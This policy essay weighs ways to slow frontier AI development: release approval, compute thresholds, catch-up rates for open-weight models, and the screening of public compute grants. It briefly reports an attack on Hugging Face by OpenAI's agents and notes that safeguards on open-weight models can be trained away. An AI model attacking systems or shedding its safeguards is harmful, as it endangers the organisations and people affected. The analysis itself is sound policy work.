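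Anthropic has begun to follow weaker versions of these rules. It has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on new capabilities. It has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Of the three measures, the pause in releases affects ordinary users most directly.

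Using a model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The delay applies to one training run, and the company's researchers keep working during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Waiting periods are more effective because they apply to each new model. If a 14-day wait remained in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland says these estimates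 are highly uncertain. They all depend on the project's view of how strongly AI speeds up its own development, and someone who expects a weaker effect would expect waiting periods to cause shorter delays.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial cost of the delay, but not necessarily the time gained for safety. Even the cost is uncertain. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and needed the time for later stages of training anyway. The announcement doesn't include enough information to tell, though evaluators inside the company could find out. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. This is weak evidence,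 but it suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss.

Lifland argues for a far longer slowdown because making superhuman AI safe is likely to take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so the AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would go without its benefits.

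Who enforces the rules may matter as much as their content. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay by arguing that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan meets part of this objection by letting the government block training and release. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that promises internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, so current American policy doesn't meet Karpf's objection.

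### Approval before release

The American government already has considerable influence over releases, although it has no licensing law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, but stated that it did not require a licence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these events and calls the result a de facto licensing system.

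The withdrawal lasted 19 days. A company that had built a product on either model would have had to switch models or wait, while anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines could have kept using it. Customers also had little way to judge whether it might happen again. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A published procedure with deadlines would cause less disruption, even if its safety standards were just as strict.

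A fixed review period delays access without necessarily slowing progress. If officials take 30 days to review each model, users get each one a month late, but new models arrive as often as before. The delay grows only if reviews form a queue or officials reject models. The developer can use the model during the review unless the rules cover internal use. Reviewing only releases would therefore widen the gap between what a company can do and what its customers can do, which is why Amodei's proposals also cover training and internal use.

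The number of developers who need approval matters more for access than the length of the review. Amodei's rules would apply to a few companies. The Sanders bill would require federal approval of "artificial intelligence products", with no minimum size or price. Read literally, this would include a university's model for reading X-rays, a start-up's adapted version of Llama, and Apertus if its developers wanted to offer it in the United States. The products would have to be "safe and effective", the standard that drugs must meet, and pose no threat to workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". A small team could hardly prove all that. Congress could exempt low-risk products when it wrote the detailed law, but the bill does not require it to.

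The reviewers would also have to make difficult judgements. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to avoid secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports letting the government block models, but thinks contested decisions are unavoidable because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks reliably.

### Limits on particular uses

Other laws slow the adoption of AI in a single activity without restricting its development. A 2025 Illinois law forbids AI systems to act as therapists but lets human therapists use them for administrative work. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Researchers can still train models and study these uses, and either law would have little effect on a public computing programme.

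The burden of the Illinois law falls on people who would have used therapy chatbots. Someone who can afford a therapist loses little, but for someone who can't, a chatbot might have been the only help available. Whether that person is better off without it depends on how good the chatbot is, so the case for the law depends on evidence about therapy chatbots rather than AI in general. Such evidence is easier to collect than evidence about future catastrophes. In economists' models, delays in the most dangerous sectors also work better than slowing all sectors equally.

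Sector limits do almost nothing to reduce the risks that worry Amodei and Lifland. A model that could carry out cyberattacks would be just as dangerous even if hospitals and schools never used it.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics of both kinds of restriction often say that rules protect the companies already in the lead. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The concern is reasonable, because large companies can bear fixed costs that would ruin small ones. Suppose tests, audits and compliance staff cost $20 million a year. That would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but would exceed the $12 million that Apertus's final run would have cost at $2 per GPU-hour.

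Rules that apply only near the frontier largely avoid this problem. A developer that can spend $1 billion on training can afford auditors, and smaller developers are exempt. The threshold would still discourage some newcomers, since a company approaching it would face the full cost of compliance at once, while its established rivals would already have the staff and procedures. A government could reduce this barrier by paying for the required tests.

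A limit on frontier training also holds back the leading companies first. While they wait, companies below the limit can continue at full speed and catch up. Those that rely on distilling the leaders' models would benefit less.

A ban on building data centres does much more to protect incumbents. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and under a ban nobody could challenge them by building new sites in the United States. They could also charge more for the compute they had. If the price of an H100 rose from $2 to $3 an hour, a public programme with $10 million for cloud computing would get 3.3 million hours instead of 5 million. But the largest owners would lose their planned expansion, which they value highly, so they have good reasons to oppose a ban even though it would shield them from competition.

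Supporters of a moratorium can reply that the present system already favours these companies. States give them tax breaks, and residents worry about having to pay for the new power lines. New York's order calls for regulators to consider a fund that data centres would pay into for grid improvements and clean energy. Such charges would make large companies pay the costs they impose without freezing anyone's share of the chips.

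Amodei's critics also question the motives behind the plan. Karpf observes that Amodei's concern about the dangers didn't lead him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and wants stricter measures, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race too. But Amodei opposes two provisions that a company seeking protection would probably want. His plan would let states pass stronger laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still be liable for the harm it caused.

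### Moving abroad and catching up later

Slowing AI in one place may move the work elsewhere. If one American county bans data centres, a company can move to the next, and if the whole country bans them, the company can try to build abroad. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this with its export ban, which could work for some time because other countries depend heavily on American chips. The ban would also seriously harm countries that had done nothing to speed up the AI race, including those whose researchers have only a few hundred chips.

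Limits on frontier training would not remove existing data centres, but they could let foreign developers catch up. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Amodei would tighten export controls to protect the lead. These controls slow Chinese developers, but they also limit compute for Chinese universities and start-ups that are not developing frontier models.

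Another objection is that a halt may end in a sudden jump. Suppose governments stopped frontier training for two years but companies kept buying chips and raising money at the usual rate. When the halt ended, a developer could go straight to a training run 25 times larger than the last one. It would skip the intermediate models that would have given researchers, regulators and the public some warning of what was coming.

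A ban on building data centres would make the jump smaller, because hardware would stop accumulating, but methods would still improve and developers would get more out of the chips they had. A limit that rises in steps avoids most of the problem, because developers keep training somewhat larger models and can learn from each one. Amodei's proposals resemble a stepped limit more than a halt. The Sanders moratorium would end all at once, although the effects would be gradual because data centres take time to build.

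### What Americans think

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). A Gallup poll cited by McGuireWoods (2026) found that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities. A July survey cited by Lansing found that more than three-quarters of Californians opposed new data centres in their region.

These results help explain why governors of both parties have restricted data centres, but they don't show support for any particular way of slowing AI. Someone may oppose a local data centre because of its water use without having a view on frontier training, or fear superhuman AI without minding a data centre nearby. People who want slower development may also use AI regularly. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the November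 elections.

Opposition to a company's data centre is also weak evidence of how people would feel about a university's. New York's exemption for research has attracted much less attention than the moratorium itself. To find out whether the public would accept a pause that allows shared research machines, legislators would have to ask about that directly and tell people how much power such a machine would use and who could run programs on it.

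## Whether wider access makes AI more or less dangerous

A slowdown that exempts shared research machines is safe only if people can't do much harm with those machines. How much harm they could do depends on how quickly people with small budgets can reproduce what took a large budget to achieve, and on what they can download without training anything themselves.

### How abilities spread

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences of falling costs. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a better model, which helps the richest developers as well as everyone else.

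Suppose a large company, a smaller firm and an individual each spend their own fixed amount every year while chips and methods improve. The company gets a new ability first, the firm later, and the individual last. By then the company has abilities the other two can't match. In practice, the largest companies also increase their spending faster than everyone else, which extends their lead.

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to spread in the same order. The largest developers will usually encounter them first, which will give them some time to warn governments and build defences, though they may not notice the abilities without careful testing. Their lead offers less protection when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times the budget gains almost nothing on that task.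 If a harmful task had a similar ceiling, defenders could no longer rely on having the better model.

### How long a small budget takes to catch up

Let C be the compute in a large training run, A the smaller amount that someone else has, and r the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. After t years, the same ability takes C/rᵗ. The smaller budget is enough once this has fallen to A, which gives

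t = ln(C/A) / ln(r)

A month on 32 H100s, the size of a generous American grant, provides about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 3,000 times larger. The grant's recipient would catch up in 7.3 years if r is 3, or 3.5 years if r is 10. A country that can use as much compute as Switzerland used for Apertus would need 2.5 years or 14 months, respectively.

Estimates of r vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That rate makes r about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

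Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into a single measure of ability and fitted this equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

They estimated an average k of 0.168 by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Improvements in methods and data raise b, which grew by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k differed so much between generations of Llama that the plausible range for r was 1 to 50.

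The best current estimate is probably 10× per year. Ho suggested it in an early 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. The estimate is meant to include the later stages of training, which older estimates mostly miss. MIRI is a research institute that focuses on catastrophic risks from AI. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. This method gives a weighted average of 60× and a median of 16×.

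| Estimate | r | Years for the grant to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Ho's range | 2 | 11.6 |
| 2024 study of 231 models | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 4.5 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 3.5 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.9 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2.0 |

A single value of r may also be wrong for small budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would need over 20,000 times less. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, in which case people with little compute would gain less from it. At 10²³ FLOP,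 the scale closest to the grant, the study's figures imply an r of only 2.23, which would lengthen the wait to ten years. However, these figures depend on extrapolating from small experiments by five orders of magnitude.

Better chips shorten the wait for anyone whose budget is in dollars. Chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so r should be multiplied by 1.49 for these budgets, which cuts the wait at an r of 10 from 3.5 years to about three. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 270 times larger by the time the grant catches up, assuming the 3.5-year wait.

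### What people can download

The calculation assumes that everyone trains their own model, but anyone can download an open-weight one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly 176 times what the grant provides, and its users don't pay for that training. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. The difference is within the margin of error, although Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute to train. A researcher or a criminal could therefore get close to GPT-5's abilities less than six months after its release, instead of waiting several years.

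Changing a downloaded model also takes little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how developers taught smaller models to reason by distilling DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Training on about 4 billion tokens can be enough. For a model with 32 billion weights, that takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 2% of the grant. The 32-billion-weight model scored 62% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1.

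Small models lose abilities. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 34% on the same test, so a person with one ordinary graphics card can't copy everything a frontier model does. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models from a year or less before (*Open-weight models*).

### How far open-weight models trail

The delay matters a great deal for hacking abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures it by matching each open-weight model with the closed models that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI does much the same for general ability.

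| Date of result | What the test measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

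The two hacking results come from different tests and different models, so they don't show that the gap has widened since July. On AISI's short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. No one was defending the network against the attack, so the result is a weak guide to what would happen at a well-protected organisation.

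Other evidence suggests that open-weight models are further behind than some of these figures imply. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Chinese models have improved steadily in CAISI's results since early 2025 but have never caught up. In his newsletter, Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he suspects that a popular index of general ability represents the frontier poorly and makes open models look closer to it than they are. He expects them to stay close in coding, where training data is plentiful.

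AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four to seven months is long enough to fix a known flaw in a web browser, but a hospital replacing old equipment may need years. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not predict when open-weight models will match them.

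Price does little to prevent attacks that use AI. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### The argument that openness makes AI safer

In the summer of 2026, supporters of open weights made their case to the American government in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Twenty-five companies and organisations issued the letter on 24 July, and more than 270 had signed it by 3 August.

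The signatories concede that nobody can control a model's weights after their release, but argue that openness also reduces risk. Researchers everywhere can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to simulate attacks and respond to them. Closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and when only a few companies supply advanced AI, each becomes a "single point of failure". The signatories also ask the government to provide shared datasets, tools for testing models, and more compute for researchers and start-ups, so they see open weights and public infrastructure as parts of one policy.

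Many signatories would profit from that policy. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power. Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models, and Perplexity and Replit build products that cost less to run if good models are free. The letter also defends distillation as a legitimate technique, which suits developers who train on their rivals' outputs. Some signatories, including the non-profits Mozilla and EleutherAI, have less to gain. Willison (2026) points out in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, signed later. The signatories' interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make the letter's arguments wrong.

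Each argument depends on a slightly different kind of access. Researchers need a model's weights to find hidden flaws in its internal calculations, and AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research. A security team defending a network may need only a capable model that its supplier won't withdraw, which could be a closed model. Open weights are most useful to defenders who can't send confidential data to another company, or who need a model that no supplier can change.

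### What nobody can undo

In Anthropic's reply, published three days later, Amodei writes that the company has never sought a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he disputes the claim that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expects the reverse in biology, where AI might help someone create a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. In software, by contrast, a company can send one fix to every customer within days.

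The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block harmful requests, ban users and withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a copy of an open-weight model that someone runs privately. A developer can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but others can often train the refusals away. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models.

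Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but not for the weaker models that start-ups and universities build. This would affect almost no current public computing projects. It would work only if other countries took part, because a Chinese company can publish weights that Americans download. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks, since it would be a victim too.

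Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because free models compete with the closed ones it sells. When the American government forced it to withdraw two models in June, it had objected that other companies' models had similar abilities. The Next Web compares this objection with the letter's argument that a restriction removes a model only from people who obey the rules. The comparison is partly fair, but nobody can reverse a release of weights, whereas the government reversed its June order within three weeks.

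Closed models are not completely secure either. Pilz and colleagues warn that rival companies, foreign governments or terrorist groups might steal the weights of the most capable ones. The thief could then use the model without outside monitoring, and the public would get none of the benefits of an open release.

### What has happened so far

The best-known case of defence with an open model is Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A criminal gang can change its methods in a week, which is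 faster than a hospital can. The case shows that an open-weight model can help skilled defenders in an emergency. It doesn't establish that a closed model would have done worse, or that less skilled defenders would have succeeded.

There is also practical evidence of the danger. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack people who had not yet received them. Each working attack cost about $1,000. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can reduce this risk by sending out fixes as soon as it publishes them. A closed model might find the same attacks, but its developer could detect and stop customers who tried to use it this way.

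Nobody seems to have counted the safety flaws that researchers have found with public or donated compute, and the programmes' published totals don't separate safety work from other research. Individual projects show what such compute makes possible. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of BigScience, a research collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on supercomputer time granted by public bodies. Another example is the Apertus team's work on stopping a model from reciting its training text. It is plausible that wider access leads to more safety research, but the effect has not yet been measured.

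### Concentrated power as a danger

Concentrated control of AI can be dangerous even if no outsider misuses a model. If thousands of hospitals and banks depend on one supplier, a single fault can affect all of them. A company's leaders, or a government that controls the company, could use superior AI to gain power over everyone else. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful models and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people.

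Open weights reduce dependence on suppliers, because a hospital can keep running a model whatever happens to the company that made it. They do much less to prevent domination by a state. As Amodei points out, the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Publishing other models would not remove that government's advantage. In direct contests, such as financial trading or war, even a small lead may be decisive.

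A free model also gives less power to people with fewer chips, because they can run fewer copies of it. With the computing power it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could run about 54,000 times as many copies of an open-weight model as a university with 32 H100s. Public compute can let the university examine the model and use it independently, but not compete with OpenAI on anything that needs millions of copies.

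Concentration also helps safety in one way, because a government can supervise five developers more easily than five thousand. Pilz and colleagues think that oversight of the largest developers can deal with the most severe risks for a time, because those developers usually reach new abilities first. But this arrangement gives a few companies and their supervisors even more power, so people who trust their government will find it safer than people who don't.

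Supervision also gets harder each year as training needs less compute. *The Closing Window* points out that a legal limit on training compute has to fall to keep covering the same abilities. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year (r = 3), a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is low enough to include Apertus. If it falls by a factor of 10 (r = 10), the limit would have to drop to 10²³, which would include many smaller projects. Limits on compute would stop working altogether if a dangerous model could eventually be trained on a single consumer chip.

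### Which harms need large amounts of compute

Some harms depend on the largest training runs, while others need almost no compute. The table separates the effect of a small public grant from that of publishing a model's weights.

| Harm | What it requires | Effect of a small grant | Effect of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over a model more capable than any before it | A frontier training run | Almost none | Many more people can run and alter the model |
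| Cyberattacks | A capable model and enough chips to run it | Small, since attackers can rent chips | Large if the model is better at hacking than existing open ones |
| Misuse of specialised biological models | Suitable data and expertise, sometimes with little compute | Possibly significant | Potentially severe and permanent |
| Disinformation and discriminatory text | A model that is already free to download | Almost none | Small, unless the new model is much more persuasive |

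Biology is the main exception to the rule that danger comes from scale. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The grant could pay for 330 such training runs. AlphaFold is very useful to medicine, but related models could help people design weapons, and a regulation based only on training compute would miss them. A small-grant programme therefore has more reason to examine a proposal's subject than its size.

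Refusing a small grant would do very little to prevent most other harms, and honest researchers with no budget would lose the most. The grant's 23,040 GPU-hours would cost about $46,000 at $2 an hour, which a criminal gang or a government could easily pay. Either could also start from a downloaded model that took far more compute to train than the grant provides.

However, a developer could use a very large public allocation, such as most of a European gigafactory, to build a frontier model. It would then face the same choice as any company over whether to publish the weights. If it published them, everyone would get the model's abilities on the day of release, and defenders would lose the months they now have to prepare.

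## Access rules that try to combine wide use with restraint

With SB 53, California has tried both to widen access to computing power and to restrain the largest AI developers. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the law requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office. It also sets up the consortium that is planning CalCompute, the state's public computing cluster. More than a year after Governor Newsom signed the law, the consortium was still preparing an assessment of the state's computing resources and workforce needs, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026).

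One law can treat frontier developers and public grant recipients differently because a frontier training run uses thousands of times as much compute as a typical public grant provides.

### Compute thresholds

Governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Rules can instead use training compute, which developers can calculate in advance. California's duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

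The European Union's stricter duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but if the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

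The table compares both thresholds with the computing that public programmes provide. The programme figures assume H100-class chips running at 40% of their peak speed, except for Apertus, whose developers published a total.

| Public computing | FLOP | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 250-hour run from a large NAIRR request | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
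| A month on 32 H100s | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Average Indian grant | 5.6 × 10²² | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Apertus, final training run | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 67% | 7% |
| All of Isambard-AI for nine months | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 510% | 51% |

Ordinary grants provide too little computing power to trigger even the EU's lighter duties, which start at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute and require developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those duties apply only to models that developers put on the European market.

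National model projects are much closer to the stricter threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of genuinely open models are exempt from some of the paperwork below that level but have to meet every duty above it. The main runs for Apertus 1.5 added about 2 million GPU-hours to the original 6 million. If all the added hours went into the 70-billion-weight model at the original speed, its total would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. A somewhat larger Swiss model could therefore bring a group of universities under rules designed for frontier companies.

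Companies have built all the models known to exceed the EU threshold so far. Epoch AI identified 33 by mid-2025, though it had to guess the training compute of many of them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. To keep the number of regulated developers small, the EU would have to raise the threshold. But training gets more efficient each year, so the EU would have to lower the threshold to keep regulating models with the same abilities. The Commission can designate individual models, which helps, but someone has to test them first.

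Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the forecast is right and the unit doesn't grow, each person will have about three to nine models to cover by the end of 2028. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

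Some proposed treaties would set thresholds low enough to affect ordinary public computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several. The strictest, listed under Scher, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring or a licence above 10²² FLOP or 16 H100s. Training Apertus would be illegal, and a month on 32 H100s would need official oversight. Another proposal, listed under Miotti, would ban any machine faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, equal to about 10,000 H100s. The main part of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has slightly more than that. Governments that wanted both such a treaty and public compute would have to license their own research centres. This may be easier than licensing private ones, because public centres already record who uses their machines.

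### What training thresholds miss

Very little further training can make a model more capable or more dangerous. Under the EU's rules, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts projects like AI Singapore's adaptation of Llama, which took little more than 1% of the GPU-hours used in the original training. It also exempts people who remove a model's safeguards or use distillation to teach a small model to reason.

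According to the law firm Freshfields, modifiers who don't know how much compute the original model took should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for models under the stricter duties, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The month on 32 H100s provides 1% of the higher threshold and almost exactly the lower one.

A training threshold also ignores the computing that people use to run a finished model. Running a 70-billion-weight model takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A user could have the model attempt a programming problem 10,000 times, at 2,000 tokens per attempt, and keep whichever attempt passes an automatic test. This would take 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about two hours on one H100, and could solve a problem that the model almost always fails on a single try.

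In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a model that answers once might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to gain an ability, while one that samples many answers or reasons for longer might need only 10²⁴. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they would put the second model well below the EU threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's abilities. It would be hard to choose the right total, though, because a homework helper with millions of users needs far more inference than a single criminal does.

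Cloud companies could instead check who their customers are, as banks do. Ansari traces this idea to Egan and Heim, who proposed it for customers developing advanced AI. These checks suit training because a large run uses many chips for weeks under one customer's name. But inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests, and monitoring them intrudes much more on users' privacy.

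Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that major companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None of the 20 was adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the model itself, and fine-tuning could remove the controls built into a model. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

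### Conditions on public computing

Public programmes learn much more about their users than a threshold reveals. NAIRR applicants must use an institutional email address and list every team member, with their citizenship if they need certain restricted federal machines. The programme then publishes the lead researcher's name, the project's title and abstract, and the resources it received, according to Michael and Middelkoop. ACCESS requires users to keep their details accurate and verifiable. It can cut off people who break its rules, and it reports illegal activity to the authorities.

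These checks identify the users but do little to establish whether their projects are dangerous. None of NAIRR's six review criteria concerns dangerous capabilities. Applicants must mention restricted material, such as export-controlled code or medical records, because some machines cannot handle it.

EuroHPC also screens mainly for quality. Under its 2024 rules for AI projects, an application needs at least 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria and at least 10 in total (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Projects that pass receive computing time in order of arrival until it runs out. The scoring has no separate test for dangerous capabilities, although individual calls can add conditions. Users of the EU's AI factories must acknowledge the machines in their publications and submit a final report (EuroHPC JU).

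Searches found no detailed review rules for Britain's AI Research Resource or India's portal, so it is unclear whether either screens for danger. Sweden leaves much of the responsibility to users. NAISS (2026), which runs the country's academic supercomputing, requires users to comply with export restrictions and sanctions and expects them to publish their results.

Other institutions may catch a dangerous project before it reaches a public machine. NSF's *Chapter II*, the agency's instructions for ordinary grant proposals, has a heading for life-science research that people could misuse. But NAIRR doesn't require applicants to hold an NSF grant, so a project could get computing time without going through NSF's grant process.

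Basic screening of applications would take little work. Applicants could state on the form whether their project involves dangerous pathogens, hacking tools or removing a model's safeguards. NAIRR received about 40 requests a month in its first 15 months. If a tenth of them raised a concern, specialists would examine about four a month. Applicants could lie or change direction after the award, so staff would also need to follow up during the project. They could begin by pausing a suspicious job and asking for an explanation. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* cites research on shared fisheries and forests, which found that long-lasting institutions tended to match penalties to the seriousness of the offence.

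Requiring teams to publish their results can reduce security. Publication lets the public benefit from the computing it paid for, but a team that trained a dangerous biological model should not have to release it. NAIRR asks teams to make their products public "to the extent possible", according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for applicants. That wording allows exceptions, but a clear rule for hazardous results would be safer.

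NAIRR Secure, a separate part of the pilot, provides protected computers and data storage for research on sensitive data. It is meant to keep personal records, such as those of patients, private. The same kind of facility could also hold hazardous model weights if the programme decided which projects had to use it.

### Computing time for safety research

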